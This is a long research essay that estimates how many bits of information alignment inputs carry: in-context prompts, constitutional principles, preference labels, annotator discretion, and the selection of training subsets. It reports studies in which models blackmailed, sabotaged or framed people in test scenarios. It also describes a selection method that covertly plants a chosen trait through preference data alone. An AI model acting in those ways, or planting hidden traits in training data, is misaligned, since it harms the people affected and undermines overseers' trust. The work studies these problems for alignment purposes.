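A base model can act as an assistant without any change to its weights. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) use a method called URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"), which puts a fixed block of text before every user's question and lets the base model continue the document. The block has 671 words, or 1,011 tokens, so everything they add to the base model's behaviour has to fit on a page or two.

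### What the prompt contains

The text opens with a statement that a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant follows, which gives the base model a kind of document to continue. The next six sentences are instructions that Lin and colleagues took from Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The assistant should be helpful, respectful and honest, and give detailed, well-structured answers in an engaging tone. It must avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content even if it would help the user, and it may turn down some controversial topics.

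Three questions with sample answers come next. The first user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The assistant offers sympathy, declines to help, and suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting the theft. The second user asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The answer lists six numbered techniques, each with a short explanation, and ends with a reminder that coercion is illegal. The third answer gives a similar list of renewable energy sources.

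Lin and colleagues copied this style from ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose answers people tend to like. They presume that those systems learned to write lists through large amounts of human feedback. If so, the prompt condenses some of what OpenAI's annotators taught them.

The researchers also rejected a bare apology for the torture question and wrote the longer reply instead. They tried one, three and eight examples and chose three as a compromise between quality and cost. Searching a collection of 800,000 examples for the ones most similar to each new question did worse than using the same three restyled answers every time. A different set of three did just as well, averaging 4.64 out of 5 against 4.63, so these particular questions are not special.

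### The few tokens that post-training changes

The idea for the prompt came from comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 questions, always taking its most likely token. At every position, they gave the base model the question and the chat model's answer so far, and checked where the base model ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked 77.7% of these tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The remaining 7.8%, which they call shifted, were often words such as "However", "cannot", "Thank" and "Remember". Words that state facts were mostly unshifted, and the two models differed most near the start of an answer.

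Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. It is good evidence that the chat model's facts come from pre-training. But they count refusals and safety warnings as style, and when someone makes a dangerous request, the choice between "Sure" and "cannot" determines whether the model helps. The method also hides how much of the answer follows from that choice, because the base model is given the answer so far and can predict every later token of a refusal it would never have started.

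Each shifted token also takes at least two bits to specify, because a token outside the top three has a probability of at most one in four. A 300-token answer with the average share of shifted tokens has about 23 of them, which together take at least 46 bits.

### How well the prompt works

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 1,000 prompts, 200 of them designed to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4 scored the answers to the other 800 on five qualities, including helpfulness, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the harmful prompts for safety. All scores run from 1 to 5.

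| Model | Method | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Question in a simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | Plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Llama-2-7B | Meta's post-training | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | Question in a simple template | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
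| Llama-2-70B | URIAL, one example | 4.60 | 4.88 | 4.62 |
| Llama-2-70B | URIAL, three examples | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70B | Meta's post-training | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

The prompt did slightly better overall than Meta's post-training on the larger model and slightly worse on the smaller one. The larger model's safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.88 with the instructions and a single example. That example was the answer about renewable energy, so the prompt contained no example of a refusal. The model's safer answers must have come from the instructions, or from its general ability to predict how the polite author of the energy answer would treat a harmful request. The comparison does not separate these two explanations.

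Later tests were less favourable to URIAL. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested it on MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores two-turn conversations out of ten. Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 with URIAL, while the post-trained version scored 8.74. The base model of GPT-4 scored 7.96 with URIAL on the first turn but only 5.04 on the second, while the post-trained GPT-4 scored about 9 on both. Part of the drop occurred because URIAL's examples are all single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding more good examples also helped, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, and scores remained below those of the post-trained models.

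Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its text. Lin and colleagues had the model always choose the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no prompt, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Zhao and colleagues also found that removing the written rules made almost no difference to the scores. But MT-Bench mainly tests ordinary helpfulness, so the rules may still matter when a request is harmful.

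### A thousand tokens and many drafts

At the one to three bits per token assumed for LIMA, the URIAL prompt takes about 1,000 to 3,000 bits, or less than half a kilobyte. This is a rough estimate, though Vergara-Browne and colleagues have measured the lengths of programs built on prompts. LIMA's training set is about 740 times as long. The only part of the prompt that concerns conduct is four of its six instructions, which total 57 words, or perhaps 90 to 260 bits. The true figure is probably near the lower end, because "sexist" is easy to predict after "racist" in a list of things to avoid.

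A writer can put a lot of work into a short prompt without making it more informative. Suppose a model generates n drafts without regard to the writer's values, and the writer tests them all and keeps the best. A reader of the chosen prompt can learn at most log₂ n bits about what the writer wanted, however long the testing took. That is about ten bits for a thousand drafts and twenty for a million.

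Choosing drafts in rounds can add more information. A writer who compares 200 drafts at once adds at most 7.6 bits. Suppose the writer instead picks the best of four drafts, has the model generate four variations on it, and repeats this for fifty rounds. The writer still reads 200 drafts but can add up to 100 bits, because each choice affects the drafts that come next. When people compose the text themselves, only its length limits how many bits they can add.

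### Cheap words with rich meanings

In the phrase "helpful, respectful, and honest", the last word is easy to guess. If the base model gives it a probability of one in eight, encoding it takes three bits. A description of honesty would take far more, because explaining when an omission misleads, or how to break bad news truthfully, to someone who lacked the idea would fill many pages. But the base model has already learned from many accounts of honest and dishonest people, so the word only has to indicate which learned pattern to follow. Similarly, a ten-digit telephone number is enough to reach a person, although it contains almost no information about them.

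One reading of this is that the model had already learned from pre-training what honest conduct consists of, and the writers of the prompt only pointed to it. The opposite reading is that the pointing is decisive, because the same base model can write liars and flatterers just as fluently. Without the prompt, Llama-2-70B's answers to harmful requests averaged 1.50 for safety. Instructions can also point a model toward bad conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that a two-sentence instruction to be ruthless made a model misbehave more often.

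The two readings differ mostly over what counts as having values. A base model that can describe honest conduct in detail has knowledge of honesty. But if values are lasting tendencies to act, it has few settled values until a prompt or further training selects among the characters it can write. On that definition the second reading is better, even if the selection takes only a few bits. The first reading is still right about where the content comes from. Someone who writes "honest" gets the base model's version of honesty, including whatever it implies about white lies and tactful silence, and has to use more words to get a different version.

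### From sixteen principles to 180,000 comparisons

Developers also use written principles to produce training data. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wrote 16 principles for each of two stages of training. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which readily answered harmful requests. When a user asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The team then asked it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It replied that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The team then asked it to revise its answer to address these problems, and it did.

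The team ran four such rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers, about 730,000 in all. In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose between them according to a randomly drawn principle. One principle asks for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The team used these 182,831 comparisons to train a preference model, which scores answers, and then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write answers that score highly. Crowdworkers judged this assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for harmlessness.

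If the principle about the wise and friendly person is of typical length, the 16 principles for the second stage take about 550 to 1,700 bits. Bai and colleagues note how few bits are involved and add that "it's worth studying these bits carefully". The two stages turn the principles into more than 900,000 answers and comparisons, but these hold no further information about what the authors of the principles wanted. Anyone with the same models, prompts and random draws could regenerate them. LIMA's curators put far more of their own text into a thousand examples. (The principles were not the only human input, though. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and the team trained for helpfulness with 135,296 human comparisons.)

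The rest of the content comes from the models, which have to interpret each principle in each case. One published example starts with a request for advice on stealing from a grocery store. By the third revision, the response describes theft as illegal and unethical and suggests food banks. The model's fourth critique is that frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the last revision drops the legal point. The questionable judgment that the word "illegal" may be too intense for a child came from the model.

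Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. With large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. Using more principles did not improve the harmlessness scores either, although the team expected it to make the answers more varied. The revisions seem to have depended much more on the model's general concept of harm than on the exact wording of the principles.

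*C3AI* (2025) offers similar evidence. It fine-tuned a small model on 11,230 conversations, once with 58 of Anthropic's principles and once with a subset of 15. The 15-principle version was better at resisting attempts to get around its safety training (0.68 against 0.58), and the two did about equally well on a test of misuse. Both were safer than the original model. But when a judge model compared answers principle by principle, it chose the 58-principle version's answers over the original model's only 46% of the time. The 58-principle version did worst on broad, positive principles such as putting humanity first. The judge was also a small model, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but training with a principle evidently does not guarantee answers that fit it better.

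In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) reduced the constitution to roughly one instruction, to do what's best for humanity. A model used it to choose between answers, and the team trained a preference model on the choices. The 175-billion-parameter preference model was almost as good at rejecting stated desires for power or survival as one trained on principles written for those traits. For many of the traits, only large models did well, although the instruction was the same for every size, as one would expect if the model supplies the instruction's meaning.

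The drawback is that the model also determines what is best for humanity. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that such a short constitution leaves important normative questions to "an opaque AI model", and they found that more specific principles gave finer control over particular harms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes deep learning systems as in some sense inevitably majoritarian, because they express the majority view in their training data. If that is right, what counts as best for humanity under a one-line constitution depends mostly on the views of whoever wrote the most training text.

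### Longer constitutions

Developers have since written much longer documents. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely (*Our approach to the Model Spec*). In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, calls the document the final authority on how Claude should behave and says Anthropic uses it at various stages of training. In a blog post, Willison (2026) puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times that of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

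At one to three bits per token, the constitution takes about 35,000 to 105,000 bits. It is about a twentieth as long as LIMA's training set but eight times as long as LIMA's 13 refusals, and most of it is about conduct. The extra words let Anthropic specify which version of honesty or helpfulness it wants, and what should happen when they conflict. The constitution still relies on concepts the model already has. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic expects Claude to draw on human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training.

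### What happens when the document or its reasons change

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the reasons given in training data matter. In scenarios where a model working on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time. The team fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant never chose the harmful action, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and avoid deception, and removed the instructions before training. In these transcripts the assistant made the same choices but explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

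This makes sense in terms of information. A transcript in which the assistant just does its work is equally consistent with an assistant that rejects blackmail on principle and one that never noticed the opportunity. An explanation of the assistant's behavior rules out the second possibility and also gives the learner information about situations the transcript does not cover.

Conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well with three million tokens, about a tenth as many as the first set. As the last step in producing these conversations, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without this step and about 1% with it. Some of that improvement may come from simply revising the answers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the constitution.

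Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, came closer to isolating the document's effect by changing the document and keeping almost everything else the same. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Claude's constitution, and as many based on a handbook about careful work with no ethical content. They then trained small add-ons for other companies' models on each set. The constitution add-ons made the main test model, Qwen3.5-4B, more resistant to harmful requests and almost stopped it from leaking embarrassing information in simulated office work. The handbook add-ons made it less resistant to harmful requests. The document's content therefore matters, at least when the alternative contains no values. Comparing two constitutions with rival values would be a harder test. Claude Opus 5's own judgment also shaped the 45 million tokens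 it wrote for each set, so the effect is not due to the constitution alone.

Researchers disagree about how well such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about badly behaved AIs tended to disappear after reasoning training, and that documents about well-behaved AIs did little better on realistic tests. The later training may explain the difference, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmlessness, which pushed in the same direction as the documents.

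Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied what happens when later training conflicts with written principles. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and a charter with rules for doing so fairly. They trained a base model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. These examples could not show whether the crew was chosen for fairness or profit. Because of the documents, the model followed the charter 90% of the time when the two later conflicted. When the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the assistant chose profit over the charter, that rate fell to 13%.

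The documents also did little for rules that the examples never demonstrated. When the examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses, the model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the charter. Part of the reason may be that the charter's rules are arbitrary, such as giving priority to the crew with the fewest runs that year. Baines and colleagues invented the world so that pre-training would not affect the results, so the base model had no existing concept that the documents could refer to. Real constitutions may work better because they are about honesty and harm, which base models know well. Most of the results also come from a single training run per condition.

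The 164 examples changed the model's behavior but had little effect on its answers in ordinary conversation. Those answers still repeated the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, about as often as answers from the version that actually put rules before profit.

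## Preference labels: what annotators decide

A constitution includes at least some of its authors' reasons. Many developers also train assistants on preference labels, which record choices without reasons. To create a label, an annotator reads a request and two responses and marks the better response. In Constitutional AI, a model did most of this labeling for harmlessness, but the annotators for the datasets below were mostly people.

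### From choices to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, then had annotators rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. With these rankings they trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and a response and outputs a single number r. The difference between two scores gives the probability that an annotator would prefer response A to response B:

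P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. As in Constitutional AI, reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the choices.

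Annotators may want different things. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes each annotator as having their own unobserved reward function, while the standard procedure fits one function to everyone's choices. If 60% of annotators always prefer a frank answer and 40% always prefer a gentle one, the reward model learns the same scores as it would if every annotator chose the frank answer 60% of the time.

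### At most one bit

A label with two possible values holds at most one bit. A ranking can hold more, but it holds fewer bits than it has comparisons, because some comparisons follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Nine responses give 36 pairs but only 9! possible orders, so a ranking without ties holds at most 18.5 bits. This redundancy caused problems for Ouyang and colleagues, whose reward model overfitted when they shuffled the comparisons together as if they were separate pieces of evidence. Their 33,000 rankings hold at most about 150,000 bits if each covers four responses, and about 610,000 if each covers nine.

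Annotators also make mistakes, which lowers the figure. Suppose some rule settles which response is better, and an observer who does not know the rule considers both answers equally likely. Write Y for the rule's answer, L for the label and e for the chance that the annotator marks the wrong response. Then

I(Y; L) = H(L) − H(L | Y) = 1 − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The first term is one bit, because the two labels are equally likely. Once Y is known, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the annotator made an error, which has entropy h(e). An error rate of 10% leaves 0.53 bits per label, 25% leaves 0.19, and 50% leaves none.

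### Twenty-one principles and two safety datasets

Using this formula requires knowing what counts as an error. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how much stated principles leave to the annotator in deciding which response is better. They call this latitude alignment discretion and compare it with the discretion of judges, who also apply general principles to particular cases.

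Buyl and colleagues studied the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The test sets have 2,354 and 16,422 pairs of responses, respectively. Neither dataset comes with a complete list of principles, so they used 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered public views on how a chatbot should behave. The principles include being as helpful as possible, avoiding racism and sexism, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. They used GPT-4o to label each pair separately for each principle, marking which response adhered to it better or that neither clearly did.

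A pair has consensus if at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other. It has conflict if some principles favour each response, and indifference if no principle favours either. The annotator has to decide in cases of conflict or indifference. Conflict occurred in 15–20% of pairs.

When the principles agree on which response is better, the annotator has nothing left to decide. Buyl and colleagues define discretion arbitrariness as the share of these consensus pairs on which an annotator chose against the principles, excluding pairs where the annotator had no preference. For the human labels, it was 28.9% in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

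They use principle supremacy to measure how annotators resolve conflicts between principles. The supremacy of principle c over principle c′ is the share of pairs on which the annotator sided with c, out of all pairs where the two principles favour different responses. A principle is absolute if its supremacy over every other principle is 1. They calculated a weight for each principle from these shares, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. The HH-RLHF annotators treated no principle as absolute. They gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave least to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, as one would expect from people whose task was to judge harm.

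The main weakness of the study is that it defines "consensus" as agreement among GPT-4o's own 21 verdicts. When GPT-4o acted as an annotator and picked the better response, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time. On HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against it 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. Those two models do not get tired or click carelessly, so much of their disagreement probably comes from interpreting the principles differently or weighing something else. The same must be true of some human disagreement. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that judging even a single principle, such as rejecting cruelty, can require discretion.

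The definition of consensus is also easy to meet, because one principle is enough if the other 20 don't favor either answer. One of the 21 is that the assistant should not act as if it were giving official professional advice. An annotator who finds an evasive answer useless and picks the informative one could count as arbitrary because of that principle alone. Few people would endorse the whole list anyway, since one principle puts the common good above individual rights and another puts individual liberty above collective welfare.

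### How far models reproduce the priorities

Buyl and colleagues also trained reward models on the human labels, then used the reward models to train language models. They compared each model's ranking of principles by priority with the human ranking. Their measure, discretion discrepancy, is the share of pairs of principles that the two rankings put in opposite order. It is 0% for identical rankings, about 50% for unrelated ones and 100% for a complete reversal.

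| Model | HH-RLHF (%) | PKU-SafeRLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Reward model built on Mistral-7B | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3 8B before reinforcement learning | 69.0 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3 8B after | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B before reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 42.3 |
| Mistral-7B after | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6 | 22.2 |
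| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8 | 16.1 |

The reward models reproduced most of the human order. The language models came no closer to it after reinforcement learning, apart from small changes within the margin of error. Buyl and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may not be enough to transfer human discretion to a language model.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because of how they tested the language models. They showed each model two finished responses and asked which was better, but reinforcement learning had trained the models to write answers. Llama-3 went against the consensus on HH-RLHF 66% of the time before that training and 67% after it. Both results are worse than chance, so the model was probably just bad at this kind of question. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) explains why tests on fixed responses are limited in general. A model in use can ask a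 clarifying question, refuse, or give a partial answer, and its verdicts on texts that others wrote don't show how often it does so.

### A ranking in 66 bits

One pair from HH-RLHF shows how little a label records. A user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé to get a job as a lawyer. One response asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims. The other offers to help fix it. The annotator chose the question. GPT-4o judged the question better at avoiding professional advice and serving the common good, but judged the offer more helpful and less threatening.

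The label holds at most one bit, and an observer can't tell from it which principle the annotator gave priority. The annotator may have put the common good above helpfulness, or may have been unwilling to help with a fraud, even though none of the 21 principles mentions helping users deceive other people.

A complete ranking of the principles would settle this pair and every other conflict, if the highest-ranked principle with a preference always wins. There are 21! possible rankings, or about 5 × 10¹⁹, so identifying one takes

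log₂ 21! ≈ 65.5 bits

or 66 yes/no questions. That is less than twice the information in the invented spaceship serial number in LIMA's training data. Yet it decides all 210 possible conflicts between two principles, because the answers constrain one another. Moving a single principle, say free speech, to a new place in the order takes log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits, and can reverse up to 20 of those decisions.

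No principle was absolute for real annotators, so a fixed order of principles does not fully describe their behaviour. Recording all 210 supremacy values to the nearest percentage point would take up to 1,400 bits, and would still not show in which cases helpfulness beats caution. Like the word "honest" in the URIAL prompt, the 66 bits are enough only for a reader who already understands the principles.

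An early accident at OpenAI shows how much a single bit can change when the rest of the training setup is in place. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training a language model to continue texts in a positive tone. While reorganising their code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting away from natural language, so the model kept writing fluent English while training pushed it towards the lowest ratings. Annotators had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The team was asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

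One bit is enough to describe the sign error to someone who has the correct code and data. The model could already write offensive text, and the human ratings had shown that people disliked it. The sign only determined whether training moved the model towards text that people rated highly or away from it. Every preference dataset depends on a similar convention about whether to reward the response that annotators picked. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, for example, crowdworkers picked the *more* harmful response, so training for harmlessness has to reward the other one.

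### Noise or a missing principle

If the 28.9% disagreement in HH-RLHF were pure noise, each label would carry 1 − h(0.289), or about 0.13 bits, of information about what the principles require. For PKU-SafeRLHF, with 14.4% disagreement, each label would carry 0.41 bits. At 0.13 bits per label, conveying the 66-bit ranking would take at least 500 labels. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF has about 44,000 training pairs, so its labels would carry a total of at most 5,800 bits, about as much as LIMA's 13 refusals.

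But suppose the annotators never slip and follow a twenty-second principle that is not on the list, such as not lecturing the user, which outweighs the others in 28.9% of consensus pairs. Their values then determine every label, and each label can carry up to one bit about those values, for a total of up to 44,000 bits in the dataset. The entropy of the labels and their disagreement with the 21 principles are the same whether the annotators slip or follow the extra principle.

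Annotators would also be wrong 28.9% of the time if they tossed a coin on 57.8% of pairs and were perfectly reliable on the rest. An observer who knew which pairs were the coin tosses would get 0.42 bits per label on average, three times as much as if the errors were spread evenly. Errors probably vary from pair to pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), for instance, models the chance of a reversed label as depending on features of the pair, including length, since long responses take annotators more effort.

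Counting disagreements cannot separate these explanations when each pair has only one label. An annotator who judged the same pair again a month later would often correct a slip but would stand by a conviction. Several annotators per pair, or written reasons, would also help. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, because of the cost.

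Looking for patterns in the disagreements helps somewhat, because disagreements that a rule can predict from the text are not random. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software that flags probable labeling errors. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF but only 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The second figure is a tenth of the rate at which PKU-SafeRLHF annotators went against Buyl and colleagues' consensus, which suggests that most of those departures follow some regular pattern that the 21 principles leave out. But the comparison is rough, because Pan and colleagues work with scores for single responses, not choices between two.

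Even a regular pattern need not reflect values. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the chance of choosing response A over B as

P(A chosen) = σ(η + βΔ)

Here Δ is how much better A is than B in the annotator's considered judgment, β is how well the annotator notices the difference, and η is a default leaning, such as a taste for confident or familiar-looking answers. Annotators can split evenly because the two responses are about equally good (Δ near zero) or because one is much worse in a way that few people notice (β near zero). If β and η are both zero, each label is a coin toss. When β is small, halving it cuts the information per label to about a quarter.

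Xing also proves that choice rates alone cannot separate the three quantities. Any assumed set of annotator values fits the observed choices exactly under some set of default leanings. A larger dataset of the same kind does not help, because it only makes the estimates of the choice rates more precise. This is a serious problem for safety, because hurried annotators easily miss subtly misleading answers.

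### Who the annotators are and what they are told

Developers influence the labels before anyone writes one. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Candidates ranked sample responses and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. They also graded the candidates' answers to delicate prompts. Selecting contractors this way brought some of the researchers' judgment into the labels, but the dataset does not record the candidates they rejected. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences.

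The annotators' instructions for the training labels put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The instructions for the final evaluation reversed that priority. If these were the only two options, the choice between them was worth one bit, and it affected every label where the aims conflicted. The finished model usually did as users asked even when harm could result, as one would expect from labels that put helpfulness first. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

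Anthropic's researchers took nearly the opposite approach when collecting the HH-RLHF data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), they largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and hoped that the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. At first, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers chose which workers to keep by the quality of their writing, not by which responses they preferred, and later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

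A label with 63% agreement carries about 0.05 bits of information about what the researchers themselves would have chosen. At OpenAI's 75% cutoff, it would carry 0.19 bits, nearly four times as much. The Anthropic labels may still hold plenty of information about the crowdworkers' own values, but they also partly reflect inattention. Workers often preferred responses with broken web links, even though the researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful.

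For everyday requests, the choice of annotators may not change the result much. Ouyang and colleagues hired another group without screening them, and they ranked the models in much the same order. Reward models trained on labels from four fifths of the original annotators predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators whose labels they were trained on. These tests used ordinary customer prompts, so they are weak evidence about the rare cases where values clash.

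### Interpretation, and whether disagreement averages out

Razeghi draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue that discretion of this kind is unavoidable. Even a clear principle can leave open which features of a case matter, how broadly the principle applies, and how much it weighs against others. Someone has to add a judgment, whether in the annotators' instructions, a rule for breaking ties or the way developers combine the labels. The final dataset may then seem to follow from the principles, although nobody can recover the added judgments from it. Bai, Jones and colleagues made one such judgment when they dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

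If Razeghi is right, two developers could adopt the same 21 principles in the same order and still train different assistants. This is plausible because GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 differ on consensus pairs. But developers need extra bits only where the model's interpretation of the principles differs from their own.

One objection is that much of the apparent discretion is just noise, which averages out over thousands of labels, and there is good evidence for this. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, although they became much less confident, with predicted probabilities closer to 50%. Random reversals weaken a majority without overturning it. However, training then needs more labels, since at a 30% error rate each one carries only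 about an eighth of a bit.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) provides a more direct check. Single annotators agreed with the researchers about the better summary 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators agreed 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so their verdicts were noisy too. If everyone were trying to identify the same right answer and made errors independently, with equal error rates on all pairs, the 72% and 73% figures would predict about 78% agreement for the majority of three, very close to the observed 77%. When the researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%, so most of their differences were not deep.

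The reward models of Buyl and colleagues went against the consensus on HH-RLHF about 22% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the people whose labels trained them, so training apparently removed some of the annotators' slips. The remaining 22% could be shared human judgments that the principles omit, or the reward models' own mistakes. *RLTHF* (2025) supports the view that many labels are errors. It reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that differed from a model's, and a language model trained on the altered data improved more than one trained on the original. But it measured improvement by how often the language model's answers won comparisons, which may not detect the loss of an unusual but sincere judgment.

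Averaging fails when annotators err in the same direction, or notice some differences much more easily than others. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best response, B is second and C is worst. Of the annotators, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majority is right about each pair, but the scores that best fit these figures put B above A because B beats C so often. Collecting more labels at the same rates would not correct the ranking.

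Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human labels to train models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Their instructions to annotators penalised inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying. The models trained only on these labels copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Annotators preferred these extracts to human-written summaries in 84% of cases for news and 96% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the annotators were mainly checking whether a summary matched the source, which is quick to do when the sentences are identical.

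## Selected subsets: what the choice of examples alone can carry

A preference dataset reflects the decisions of the people who wrote the texts, the people who judged them, and the developer who chose which pairs to keep. To isolate the developer's choice, researchers have to vary only the selection and leave every text and label unchanged. The comparisons of curated with random subsets came close to this, but they measured skills and chat quality. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) measured traits instead. Its method, logit-linear selection, picks a subset of an ordinary preference dataset so that a model trained on it acquires a trait chosen in advance, such as a fondness for owls. The method adds no text and changes no labels, so the trait has to come from the choice of pairs.

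### Scoring the pairs

The researchers first describe the trait in a system prompt, which is text placed before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. For owls, it tells the model that it really loves owls and brings them up in everything it writes. They then use a model to score every pair in the dataset:

w = [log P(chosen | request, s) − log P(rejected | request, s)] − [log P(chosen | request) − log P(rejected | request)]

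Here s is the system prompt for the trait, and P is the probability the model gives to a response. The first bracket is the model's preference for the chosen response with the prompt, and the second is its preference without the prompt. The score is how much the prompt increases that preference.

Suppose a user asks how to fix a dripping tap. Without the prompt, the model gives the chosen response twice the probability of the rejected one, and with the prompt 2.2 times. The prompt raises the model's preference from 1 bit to about 1.14 bits, so the pair scores 0.14. Neither response needs to mention an owl. The method subtracts the second bracket, the preference without the prompt, because the chosen response is often better anyway. Without the subtraction, it would mostly pick pairs with a large difference in quality.

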